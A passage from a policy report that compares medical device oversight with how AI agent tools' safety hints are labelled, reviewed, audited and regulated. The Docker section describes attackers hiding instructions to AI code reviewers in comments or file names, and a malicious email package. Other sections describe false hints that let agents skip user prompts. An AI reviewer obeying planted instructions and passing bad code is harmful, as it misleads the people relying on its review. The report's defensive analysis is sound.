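Authorities have to plan their own checks each year. They can demand documents and free samples, and must inspect makers' premises, without warning if necessary. If a device presents an unacceptable risk, the authority can require the maker to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the maker fails to act, the authority imposes the measure itself. Other member states then have to take matching measures, unless one of them or the Commission objects within two months. If a device breaks the rules without presenting an unacceptable risk, the maker has a reasonable period to fix it. Many wrongly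 classified apps would probably fall into this group.

### The EUDAMED database

Under the MDR, all these reports go through EUDAMED, the European database on medical devices. According to the European Commission's evaluation, the 2017 plan was for the database to be fully working and mandatory between 2022 and 2024. Four of its six modules became mandatory on 28 May 2026, as the HPRA, Ireland's device regulator, explains in *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026). These four cover companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and authorities' market surveillance. Makers had until 28 November to register devices already on sale, and notified bodies have until 28 May 2027 to enter older certificates.

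The module for incident reports was not among the four. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects makers to keep reporting incidents through national systems until the Commission declares that module functional. *EUDAMED mandatory use*, by the Norwegian certification company DNV, gives the third quarter of 2026 as the expected date. Until the module works, a regulator has to combine national records to find out whether the same pump has failed in Spain and Poland.

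### How many incidents get reported

The FDA has estimated that only 0.5% of device incidents, or one in 200, are reported, according to *The Need for Greater Reporting of Medical Device Incidents* (2019). Hospital staff may not realise that a device contributed to an injury, or may work where colleagues don't usually file reports. The estimate can only be rough, because nobody has a list of unreported incidents, and staff are surely more likely to report a pacemaker that stopped than a thermometer that read slightly low.

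Reports can also arrive late. American medical device makers have 30 days to report malfunctions that could injure someone. A *BMJ* study of some 4.4 million reports to the FDA found that makers frequently missed the deadline, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025).

MedTech Europe argues that Europe has the opposite problem. Reports of serious incidents there have risen by over 20% while corrective actions have risen by only 1%, which the association takes as a sign that much of the reporting is redundant. The extra reports may be redundant if they describe faults that makers had already corrected, but they may also show how common a known fault is, which an authority needs to know before it decides on a recall. If Europe's reporting rate were close to the American estimate of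 0.5%, a 20% increase would raise it to only 0.6%. Someone could settle the question by reading a random sample of the extra reports and counting how many contained new information.

The Commission accepts part of the industry's case in its reform proposal. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), makers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports after the first year and then every two years, and class IIa makers only when necessary. Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents, except those involving death, a serious deterioration in health or a threat to public health.

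The Commission also notes that no major safety crisis has occurred since the present regulations came in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because PIP's fraud went undetected for about nine years, longer than the MDR has applied.

### From first warnings to a higher class

Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse shows how slowly reports can lead to action. Surgeons inserted it through the vagina to support organs that had slipped out of place. In October 2008 the FDA warned doctors about complications, after receiving more than 1,000 reports over three years about mesh used for prolapse and incontinence. In July 2011 it announced that serious complications of the prolapse operation were not rare. In January 2016 it moved the mesh from class II to class III and required makers to prove it was safe and effective. In April 2019 it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling it, because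 their evidence was not good enough.

More than seven years passed between the first warning and the higher class, and more than ten before sales stopped. So authorities sometimes raise a class after products have harmed people, though here incident reports and clinical studies prompted the change more than recalls did. Europe also reclassified surgical meshes, putting them in class III under the MDR. The Commission's evaluation lists mesh, metal hips and PIP's implants among the safety problems that led to that regulation.

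Both decisions covered every product of a given type, including those from makers whose mesh had caused no complaints. Similarly, if several refund tools caused losses, a tool directory could require a prompt for every tool that moves money, whatever hints the makers had set.

### What recalls reveal about lighter review

Most medical devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, generally without a clinical trial. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* contrasts this with premarket approval, which is slower and more expensive and requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Premarket approval is meant for class III devices.

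Zuckerman and colleagues traced the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 80 of them (71%) involved devices the FDA had cleared through 510(k), and another eight (7%) involved devices exempt from review. Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that premarket approval might have revealed some of the risks sooner, although the trials might have been too small.

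Far more devices went through 510(k) than through premarket approval, which makes the 71% less damning than it sounds. According to a US Government Accountability Office count cited in the same review, the FDA cleared about 11,900 class I and II devices through 510(k) from 2003 to 2007 and approved about 170 new class III devices through premarket approval. The periods only partly overlap, but 510(k) devices made up nearly 99% of these new devices and only 71% of the worst recalls.

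Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) made this comparison properly in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, using 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. They too found that 510(k) devices accounted for nearly all recalls (97%). But at any given time, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as a 510(k) device, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

This doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices worse. Premarket approval covers products such as implantable pacemakers, in which a small fault can kill, whereas the same fault in a powered wheelchair might only strand its owner. Total recall counts also consist mostly of less serious recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 197 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices cleared through 510(k) were recalled (6.2%), but only 11 (0.3%) had a recall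 in the most serious category.

A fairer test would compare similar devices that took different routes to market. This may be possible, because the FDA cleared 228 class III devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, and 13 of the 80 devices in Zuckerman's count were in class III. Similarly, if a tool directory reviewed payment tools strictly and lookup tools lightly, the payment tools would probably still have worse incidents. To find out whether strict review helped, the directory would have to compare payment tools that had been reviewed more and less strictly.

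### The arithmetic of random audits

A directory can test listed tools at random instead of waiting for incidents. If a share *p* of all labels is false, a random sample of *n* tools will contain no false labels with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an auditor tests *n* tools and finds no false labels, the directory can be 95% confident that the true share of false labels is below about 3/*n*.

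Random audits also limit how long a false label lasts. If each tool has a probability *q* of being audited each year, a false label lasts 1/*q* years on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to throw a six. The table applies both rules to a directory of 10,000 tools, using the made-up price of €150 per test from the earlier example.

| Random audits a year | Yearly cost | Upper limit on false labels if the audits find none | Average life of a false label |
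|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €15,000 | 3% (300 tools) | 100 years |
| 300 | €45,000 | 1% (100 tools) | 33 years |
| 2,000 | €300,000 | 0.15% (15 tools) | 5 years |

An audit of 300 tools can therefore show roughly how many labels are false, but it corrects few of them. If 500 of the 10,000 labels were false, the auditor would find about 15 and could estimate the total at between 300 and 800. That is accurate enough to decide whether clients should skip prompts at all, but about 485 false labels would remain after the directory corrected those 15.

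Even 2,000 audits a year would leave about a third of today's false labels in place after five years (0.8^5 is about 0.33). If updates introduced 100 false labels a year and only audits removed them, the directory would eventually hold about 500 false labels, because each would last five years on average. These figures also assume that an audit always catches a false label. If audits caught only half, false labels would last twice as long on average.

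The directory could correct false labels much sooner by testing a tool whenever it changes. A label might then be wrong for only a day, but the directory has to find out that the tool has changed.

### Change after approval

Software updates already cause problems for medical device law. Suppose a diary app for blood thinner doses only stores what the patient types, so it isn't a medical device. An update then adds a button that calculates the next dose. The new version probably belongs in class IIb and needs a notified body's certificate, but the app store can deliver it to all the app's users overnight. If the maker still calls it a diary, no notified body will hear of the change.

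The maker of a certified device must tell its notified body about substantial changes before making them. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* explains that, under the reform proposal, the two could agree in advance on a plan for specific changes, which the maker could then carry out without prior notification. A directory of tools could borrow this idea by letting the maker of the order lookup return extra fields, such as a delivery date, but requiring a new test before the maker adds anything that writes to the database.

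Tool makers currently face no such limit. Anthropic warns that developers can change their tools at any time, including connectors with its "Verified" checkmark, which shows only that a connector met the requirements when it was reviewed. Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes in a tool's behaviour, but a shop owner would struggle to do this. If an update made the order lookup copy customers' addresses to another company, the tool's answers could look the same as before.

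### Version pinning and its limits

If a server runs on the user's own machine, a catalogue can fix the exact version that users get. Docker (2025), whose software packages programs into isolated containers, does this for the servers it builds for its MCP catalogue. Each entry identifies one commit, a saved state of the source code, by a fingerprint calculated from its contents, so changing any line of the code changes the fingerprint. A name such as "latest" doesn't fix the version, because the maker, or an attacker who breaks into the maker's account, can point it at new code.

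Pinning alone would leave users with old bugs. Docker therefore checks the makers' code every night and, if it finds a newer version, opens a request to move the pin. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then review the changes. A critical finding blocks the update, while high-severity and medium-severity findings only produce a warning. When Docker described the system in December 2025, its staff still read the reports, but the company hoped to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria.

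An attacker can hide instructions to an AI code reviewer in a comment or a file name. Docker runs its AI reviewers in containers where they can read the code but not alter it, have no direct internet access and never see passwords. This limits the damage a fooled reviewer can do to Docker's systems, but the reviewer could still report that bad code is safe.

Docker's example of what its reviewers need to catch is a malicious package that impersonated the email service Postmark. It contained one extra line, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an attacker. A conventional scanner that looks for known flaws could easily miss this, since programs normally send copies of emails. Docker's own scans had found only honest mistakes with security implications. The reviewers look for dangerous code, but Docker doesn't say that they compare the code with the tool's hints, so they might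 pass an ordinary refund function that carries a false read-only hint.

Pinning doesn't work for remote servers, which run on the maker's own machines and make up about half of the official registry. The maker may publish its source code, but users can't tell from the published code what the server is running.

A client or directory can still save the list of tools it approved and compare it with the list the server sends later. This catches a new tool, a rewritten description or a changed hint, but not a change to a tool's code that leaves the list the same.

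| What the maker changes | Pinning | Comparing tool lists | Repeating the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on the user's machine | Holds back the change until review | Misses it if the list stays the same | Can catch it |
| A description or hint on a remote server | No effect | Catches it | Can catch a label that has become false |
| Code on a remote server, with the same tool list | No effect | Misses it | Can catch it, unless the server recognises the tester |

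The last row is the most worrying, because the maker decides when the change happens and who sees it. Even a pinned local tool has a similar problem if it passes requests to a remote payment service, because the payment company can change what a request does without any change to the tool's own code.

### What tools lack

If the shop's refund tool pays €400 without a prompt, MCP doesn't oblige the tool's maker to tell anyone. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general duty to report incidents with software. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to report certain security problems, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They have 24 hours to send an early warning about a severe security incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to send a full notification, according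 to the Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A programmer's mistake in a hint would not obviously count as a severe security incident or an exploited vulnerability, although it could cost a shop just as much.

Tool users also have no shared record of incidents. If 500 shops each lose one refund, each may treat it as a small accident. If only 0.5% of them report it, the maker would hear from two or three shops, and the other shops would hear nothing.

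Clients could report problems better than hospitals do, because software can record every call automatically, while hospitals rely on busy nurses to file reports. A useful record would contain the tool's name and version, its hints at the time of the call, whether anyone approved the call and what went wrong. The client has all of this information except what went wrong, which may be discovered only when a bookkeeper compares the month's refunds with the orders. The records would also contain customers' data, so clients would have to remove names and addresses before sharing them.

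A recall would be harder to organise for tools than for medical devices. Device makers can identify the affected products by their registered numbers and write to the hospitals that bought them. A platform can switch off a tool in its own client, but the same server may also be connected to three other companies' clients. The MCP Registry can mark a server as deleted, but the catalogues that copy its data can choose whether to drop the entry. If Anthropic removed a connector from its directory, people could still use it elsewhere, and anyone with its address could add it again as a custom connector.

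A working recall would need a common list of withdrawn tools that every client checks before a call, and someone with the power to add to it. That power could do a lot of harm, because a false entry would cut an honest maker off from all its customers at once. The MDR sensibly guards against such mistakes by requiring an authority to give the exact grounds for its decision, hear the company first unless the danger is urgent, and lift the measure immediately once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

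## How tool labels are checked today

A recall removes a tool only after somebody notices that its label is false, but a directory can check the label before it lists the tool. The maintainers of the official MCP registry check who published a server but not its tools' hints. OpenAI and Anthropic check both. They check hints mostly with software, and neither lists source code among what the maker of a remote server must submit.

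| | Official MCP registry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker submits | Server's name, location and start-up instructions | Server address, test prompts, demo account if the server needs a login | Server, public documentation, test account with sample data |
| Required hints | None | Read-only, destructive and open-world, each set to true or false | Read-only or destructive, whichever applies |
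| Who checks the hints | Nobody | Software, sometimes staff | Software, and staff for some connectors |
| What follows | A listing, unless the server is malware, spam, illegal or broken | Approval, or a rejection that the maker can appeal | A "Community" listing, which Anthropic may upgrade to "Verified" |

### The official registry

A maker who publishes the refund tool's server in the registry submits a short record with the server's name and where to find it. Clients get the hints later from the server itself, so Trofimov and Novikov had to contact thousands of servers to collect them.

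The check at this stage covers the maker's right to use a name. To publish under a name that begins with io.github.anna, the maker must control the GitHub account "anna", and to publish under com.example, it must prove it controls the domain example.com. A shop can therefore be fairly sure that a server listed under a payment company's name comes from that company, but the check doesn't show whether the refund tool is read-only.

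Model Context Protocol leaves code scanning to package libraries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its registry's records. *MCP Registry Aggregators* lists security scanning as an extra that marketplaces might add, but nothing requires them to. Like Docker's reviews, these scans may never check the hints.

When the registry opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) described its contents as self-reported and invited users to flag bad entries, which the maintainers can remove. The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep buggy servers, including ones with security vulnerabilities. A read-only hint that a programmer set by mistake is a bug, so the server would probably stay. In its moderation policy, Model Context Protocol advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and names GitHub's MCP registry as an example of a catalogue that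 does more.

This division of labour is reasonable if someone downstream checks the labels. The registry is still in preview, and its maintainers intend it for marketplaces, not for clients. But if a user installs a server directly from the registry's listing, only the server's name has been verified, not the label.

### OpenAI's review

To be listed in OpenAI's directory, a maker must first verify its own identity or that of its business. It then enters the server's address and selects "Scan Tools", and OpenAI's software copies each tool's name, description, inputs and hints into the application. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also calls for test prompts and their expected responses. The demo account must work without extra steps, such as a code sent by text message, because a reviewer couldn't complete them.

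Makers can't leave a hint out here, although the standard allows it. For a time they also had to explain each value in writing. OpenAI's *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced that the form would require these explanations, to prevent avoidable rejections. OpenAI has since dropped them from its guidelines, though its review requirements still mention them. The explanations could not change a hint. If a server sent a read-only hint set to false, the maker had to correct the server and scan it again, and could not fix the problem by writing that the tool was "functionally read-only". Still, having to explain why a refund counts as read-only may help a maker notice the mistake.

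Automated review now flags hints that don't seem to match a tool's behaviour, and OpenAI may add a manual review. OpenAI doesn't explain how the software assesses behaviour. The scan imports definitions and not code, so the software probably relies mainly on names and descriptions, perhaps with the results of the test prompts. That should be enough to catch a tool called "issue_refund" that is marked read-only, but it may not catch one called "process_order" with a vague description.

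A maker whose hints fail the checks can correct them and resubmit, or appeal with new information. OpenAI promises to tell makers which checks failed, but the notice Hyunje_kim received did not identify the tool.

Some of the criteria are hard to apply literally. In its list of common reasons for rejection, OpenAI counts writing logs as a change, so a tool that writes logs isn't read-only. Nearly every web server logs the requests it receives, so hardly any tools would qualify as read-only. OpenAI presumably means logs that are part of the tool's purpose, but the tool's maker has to guess. The rule for the destructive hint is clearer, because the hint must be set to true if the tool can do something irreversible in any of its modes, including through a default setting or as an indirect side effect.

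OpenAI also rejects tools that hide many operations behind one entry. Suppose the shop's server offered a single tool called "run" that accepted the name of any operation. It would be harmless when it looked up an order and destructive when it cancelled one, so no fixed hint could be accurate. Requiring a separate tool for each operation lets the reviewer check each hint against a specific operation.

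After publishing a plugin, OpenAI periodically fetches its tool list again and compares it with the published version. A deleted tool disappears at once, a new tool appears only after it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. This process covers changes to hints and descriptions but not to the server's code, which OpenAI doesn't keep a copy of.

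### Anthropic's two labels

Anthropic uses software to scan each submitted server for compliance with its policy and, by default, lists the server as a Community connector. An automatic assessment then selects listings that seem highly useful to Claude users for a slower review, which makers can't apply for. Staff run a functional test of each tool, and a connector that passes the review becomes Verified.

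Choosing which tools get functional tests by usefulness can leave risky ones untested. A little-used tool that deletes customer records might never get a test, while a popular weather tool gets one early. Usefulness is still a sensible criterion in one respect, since a false label on a popular tool affects more people.

Verified and Community connectors must meet the same written criteria. Each tool needs a title and the applicable hint, and Anthropic requires its description to "precisely match actual functionality". The tools also run the same way in both kinds of connector, so Claude may skip the prompt for a read-only tool that no reviewer has called. Users see a checkmark for Verified connectors and, before they connect a Community one, a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

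Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit", and it may not check labels thoroughly either. The published standard for functional quality is that every tool returns a successful response when it receives valid inputs. A tool that cancels orders but carries a read-only hint would still return a successful response. The reviewer would discover the false hint only by checking the test account afterwards, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its reviewers do this.

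Missing hints account for 30% of rejections, more than any other reason, according to Anthropic. The figure probably predates automatic listing, because the same page describes an older procedure in which makers filled in a form and waited to hear whether Anthropic was interested. It also doesn't measure how many hints were false. A simple program can find a missing hint, so we would expect reviewers to find many of them. Makers respond to such a check by adding hints, which makes labels more common but not necessarily more accurate.

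### Four ways to test a label

A reviewer checking the read-only hint on the shop's order lookup tool can read the tool's description or code, watch what it does in a test account, or restrict its credentials so that it can't write data.

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | On a remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the description | The tool list | Whatever the maker left out or got wrong | Works |
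| Reading the code | The source code, and a person or model to read it | What outside services do with a request | Works only if the maker shares the code that actually runs |
| Observing test calls | A working account and a view of the stored data | Rare inputs, delayed effects, and effects outside the account | Works for effects that the account shows |
| Restricting credentials | A service that enforces read-only access | Data sent elsewhere, and writes through other credentials | Works only if the service offers limited access |

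Outsiders often have only a tool's description to check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* that 3,007 of 18,770 active servers in the official registry (16.0%) had a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to source code. They also counted 1,210 servers (6.4%) that required a secret, such as an access key, to connect.

Reading descriptions is also cheap. Zhang and colleagues built a program that assesses tools from their descriptions, and it cost an average of $1.65 per server. But their results give good reason to doubt a label checked only this way.

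### When the reviewers saw the code

Zhang and colleagues studied 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers. Their program used a language model, GPT-5.4, to assess how outside text might pass through each tool and reach the agent. The program received only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, and it flagged 143 tools as risky. At least two people then answered the same questions about each flagged tool without seeing the program's answers, first using only the description and later using the source code as well.

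| Judgment about the tool | Program and people agreed, from descriptions | Agreed once people had read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Does it return free text or only constrained values, such as an ID? | 86.7% | 62.9% |
| Does outside text come through intact? | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Does it filter that text? | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Average | 82.5% | 66.4% |

Zhang and colleagues report a slightly higher average of 83.6% for the first stage, but that includes a fourth judgment, about who could supply the text, which people did not reassess after reading the code. Agreement on the three judgments they did reassess fell by 16 points. The program's answers stayed the same, so the whole drop came from people changing theirs.

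A tool's description usually explains what the tool is for, not what it sends back. A tool that "updates a ticket" might return the whole ticket with every comment, or only its number. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 cases in which the code did not fully support the scenario the program had predicted. In 24 of them, the tool had reduced the outside text to something like an ID, a count or a status code.

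Two reviewers who read the same tool description can agree and both be wrong. If a directory tested its automated review against human reviewers, and neither had seen the code, the test would overstate the automated review's accuracy.

The study doesn't measure errors in MCP's hints, which concern changes and destruction more than returned text. The human judges were members of the research team, and they judged only the tools that the program had flagged. Descriptions were more reliable for identifying the outside source a tool draws on. People who had read the code confirmed the program's answer for 93.7% of the tools. This suggests that a reviewer can check the open-world hint from a description more safely than the read-only hint, but the question was easier because every server in the sample used some outside source.

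### Reading the code

A reviewer who has the source code can see a write operation that the tool's maker forgot to mention. AI models have become good at this. Yao and colleagues edited 20 tools so that each had a known kind of confirmation step or hint, and left four others unchanged. Both of the AI models they used classified all 24 correctly, including some in which they had moved the decisive line into a helper function.

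On real tools, the same two models agreed 95% of the time about what confirmation or hint a tool had, but only 89% of the time about whether it was destructive. The first question is about what the code contains, but whether a tool is destructive also depends on how the word is defined, so a better definition would help more there than better models would. A directory could publish 50 worked examples, including a refund, for its reviewers and tool makers to use.

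Simpler programs miss much more. The fixed-rule program that picked out tools for the models to read missed 265 of 319 destructive tools. It never found 131 of them, often because developers had registered them through a framework or generated them from a table. It found the other 134 but did not flag them as possibly destructive. A reviewer should therefore start with the tool list that the running server sends, then look for the code behind each entry.

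Even a perfect reading of a tool's code can't show what someone else's service does with the tool's requests. The code for an order lookup tool may show a single request to an order system, but not whether that system records a "last viewed" date or alerts a salesperson.

### Observing test calls

A test call can reveal such effects if the reviewer looks in the right place. The reviewer saves a copy of the test shop's orders, customers and messages, then calls the lookup with many order numbers and compares the shop's data with the copy. To test the idempotent hint, the reviewer makes the same call twice and checks whether the second call changed anything more.

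Test calls can't prove that a tool marked read-only never writes, though a single observed write is enough to disprove it. If 1,000 random lookups produce no write, the 3/*n* rule used for random audits gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of similar lookups write. A shop that makes 300 lookups a day could still get nearly one write a day. The reviewer can improve the test by choosing inputs likely to trigger a write, such as a missing order, a cancelled order and a customer with no email address.

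Zhang and colleagues also ran the 143 flagged tools with ordinary inputs. People who read the code had judged the program's predicted scenario plausible for 105 of them, but when nine of those tools ran, no outside data reached their output. The readers may have misunderstood the code, or the inputs may not have triggered the relevant part of it. A reviewer who has both the code and the test results can usually tell which happened.

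Reviewers can't always get access to the tools they need to test. Five of the 20 servers in that study required a paid plan to test all the sampled tools. A Slack tool that edits user groups works only in a paid workspace, for someone whose role allows it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of this problem by requiring the maker to provide an account, but the maker then decides what the reviewer can see. If the lookup copies each search to an advertising company, the reviewer won't see that in the demo shop. To detect it, the reviewer would have to monitor the server's outgoing traffic, which is possible when the server runs on the reviewer's own machine but not when it runs on the maker's.

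A tool may queue a job that changes the orders only that night, so a reviewer who compares the data at noon should compare it again the next day.

### Making "read-only" true by construction

A shop that keeps its own order database can create a login that can only read orders, and give the lookup tool's server only that login. If the tool's code then tries to change an order, the database rejects the change. The shop no longer depends on the maker's hint or a reviewer's skill to prevent such changes, and an update to the tool can't remove the protection.

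The method works best when each server has one job. According to Anthropic, a user signs in to a whole server rather than to individual tools. If one server offers both the lookup and refund tools, its credential has to permit refunds. The maker can set narrower limits for each tool inside the server, but then the shop is trusting the maker's code again. Two servers with separate credentials would solve this but require some extra setup.

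A shop has less control over a remote server, because it can't change the login that the maker's server uses for the maker's own database. It can only choose from the permissions that the service offers at sign-in, which Anthropic advises users to review carefully. A service that offers "read orders" separately from "manage orders", and enforces the difference, gives the shop a much better guarantee than a hint does. If the service offers only full access, the shop must rely on the other three methods.

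A read-only credential can't stop the lookup's code from sending customers' addresses to another company. To prevent that, the shop needs to restrict where the server can connect.

### What a checker's error rates mean for 1,000 tools

A large directory can't have people test every tool, so its results depend on how often its software is wrong. DCIChecker, which compares descriptions with code, has published error rates. Suppose a program for checking hints had the same error rates, and a directory ran it on 1,000 tools, 100 of which had false labels.

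On the 400 real tools that people had checked, DCIChecker flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged eight of the 203 consistent ones. At these rates, the directory's program would flag 97 of the 100 false labels and 35 of the 900 accurate ones, so only 73% of its 132 flags would be correct.

These rates are misleading because the program had flagged half of the 400 tools that Shi and colleagues used, a far larger share than in the full dataset. This overstates both the false alarm rate and the share of inconsistent tools that the program catches. The corrected estimates are that it catches roughly 83% of inconsistent tools and wrongly flags about 0.5% of sound ones (about 76 of roughly 14,800).

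Shi and colleagues also tested the program on 280 sound tools and 280 they had deliberately made inconsistent. It caught 263 of the inconsistent tools and wrongly flagged about four of the sound ones.

| Error rates taken from | False labels flagged (of 100) | Accurate labels flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right | False labels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 real tools, uncorrected | 97 | 35 | 73% | 3 |
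| 560 constructed examples | 94 | 13 | 88% | 6 |
| 400 real tools, corrected | 83 | 5 | 94% | 17 |

The last row is the best guide to a real directory, but it is a rough estimate. The correction depends on just five missed tools, so the number of false labels that pass could plausibly be from about 6 to 32.

On these figures, a flag is well worth acting on. At the invented price of €150 per test, having a person test all 88 flagged tools would cost €13,200, compared with €150,000 for the whole directory. A pass is weaker evidence. About 2% of the tools that passed (17 of 912) would have false labels, down from 10% before the check. A shop might accept that for order lookups, where most mistakes do little harm, but not for a tool that can reach its bank account.

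As labels improve, a smaller share of the program's flags is correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels were false, the program would flag about eight of them along with five accurate ones, so about 62% of its flags would be right. Reviewers used to a higher rate might start to dismiss flags just as the remaining errors became harder to find.

All of this assumes that each maker submits a tool once. OpenAI lets makers revise and resubmit, which is fair to those who made an honest mistake. But some makers will keep rewording a description until it passes the automated check, without changing the code or correcting the hint. A directory could limit this by having a person review any tool that has failed twice.

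### Labels that clients enforce

A client can ignore an MCP hint or give it any weight. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes labels that every server must supply and that software outside the agent enforces.

In one example, an agent resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books a medical appointment at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleagues who were due to attend. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as described.

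Under the proposal, each server would supply at least three labels: what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", which MCP's true-or-false hints don't allow. The agent's developer would then write rules about which data may go where and which calls must follow others.

| Type of rule | Example from the calendar agent |
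|---|---|
| Block | Private event details may not go into an email |
| Require | After a change to an event, each attendee must get one email |
| Allow without asking | The first email to each attendee about a change |
| Ask the user | Any email that might need to include private information |

A separate program would check every call against these rules before it ran, so the agent couldn't get around them by persuasion. Users would see a prompt only when a call might cause a real loss, which would help keep staff from approving prompts by habit.

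Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the attendees. They had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on real tools, so it is unclear how much work the labels would take and how often the rules would block something useful.

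The guarantee also depends on the labels being true. If the email tool's maker labelled it as unable to send data outside, the enforcing program would follow its rules and let private details through every time. A false label would do more damage than it does now, because developers would have removed the prompts that the rules made unnecessary.

Doshi and colleagues think that a company can probably trust the labels on tools it wrote itself, but that an open market needs some other source of trust. A company could use only vendors it trusts or require someone to certify the labels before it connects a tool. They hope that software will eventually be able to verify some labels against the code. MCP's working group has not settled how hints should relate to trust and human approval, which Model Context Protocol still lists as an open question.

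## What the law requires of tool makers

No law in the European Union and no federal law in the United States requires an AI agent's tool to carry a risk label, or anyone to check one. Broader laws on AI systems, software security, defective products and deceptive claims could apply to a false label, but each covers only some tools or some kinds of loss.

### The AI Act classifies systems

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs outside assessment. It is also normally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring.

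Most tools are not AI systems under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The shop's refund tool passes an order number and an amount to a payment provider without inferring anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that not every software application falls under the Act.

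The agent that calls the tool is an AI system, and its risk class depends on its purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore be high-risk even if its only tools fetched CVs and sent emails. The shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk, because refunding customers is not one of the listed uses.

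### How a provider can exempt itself

The provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, may decide that its system is not high-risk although the use is on the list. The European Commission's *Article 6* allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
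- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A program that converts CVs to a common layout could meet the first condition. A program that ranks the applicants could not use the exemption, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

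The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and give authorities the documentation on request. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 kept these duties but shortened the registration form. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* still requires the provider to name the condition it relies on, but no longer requires a summary of its grounds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) argues that a simpler form would cut costs without weakening protection. The shorter form makes outside scrutiny harder, since a competitor or journalist can now see that a provider claims a "narrow procedural task" but not why.

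Authorities can re-examine a provider's classification of its system if they have sufficient reason to doubt it. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider that made an honest mistake has to correct it and faces a fine if it misses the deadline. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can be fined for the misclassification itself. The authority must therefore tell honest mistakes from deliberate misclassification, which researchers have not managed to do for either devices or tools.

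This exemption resembles a maker's decision to put a medical device in class I, but it mainly saves the provider the work of meeting the high-risk requirements, such as risk management and human oversight. It doesn't usually avoid a review by a notified body, because providers of high-risk systems already assess their own conformity for most uses in Annex III.

### What a tool supplier owes the agent's provider

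Article 25(4) explicitly mentions tools. A company that supplies a tool that becomes part of a high-risk AI system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines.

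For the recruitment agent, the agreement could require the supplier of the email tool to state what the tool changes and to announce updates. The Act doesn't require the agreement to cover MCP's hints, and nobody outside the two companies has to test whether the supplier's statements are true. The Commission's AI Office may publish model terms, but using them would be voluntary.

The duty does not apply to suppliers that offer a tool to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exempts many MCP servers, including those that large companies publish. An open licence lets the agent's provider read the code, but the provider would have to check it.

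The 2026 amendments introduced fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 25(4). The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the fine to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator lists providers, deployers, importers and others, but not suppliers of components. An authority might therefore be able to fine the agent's provider for a missing agreement, but not a tool maker that refused to sign one.

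The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Tools under the Cyber Resilience Act

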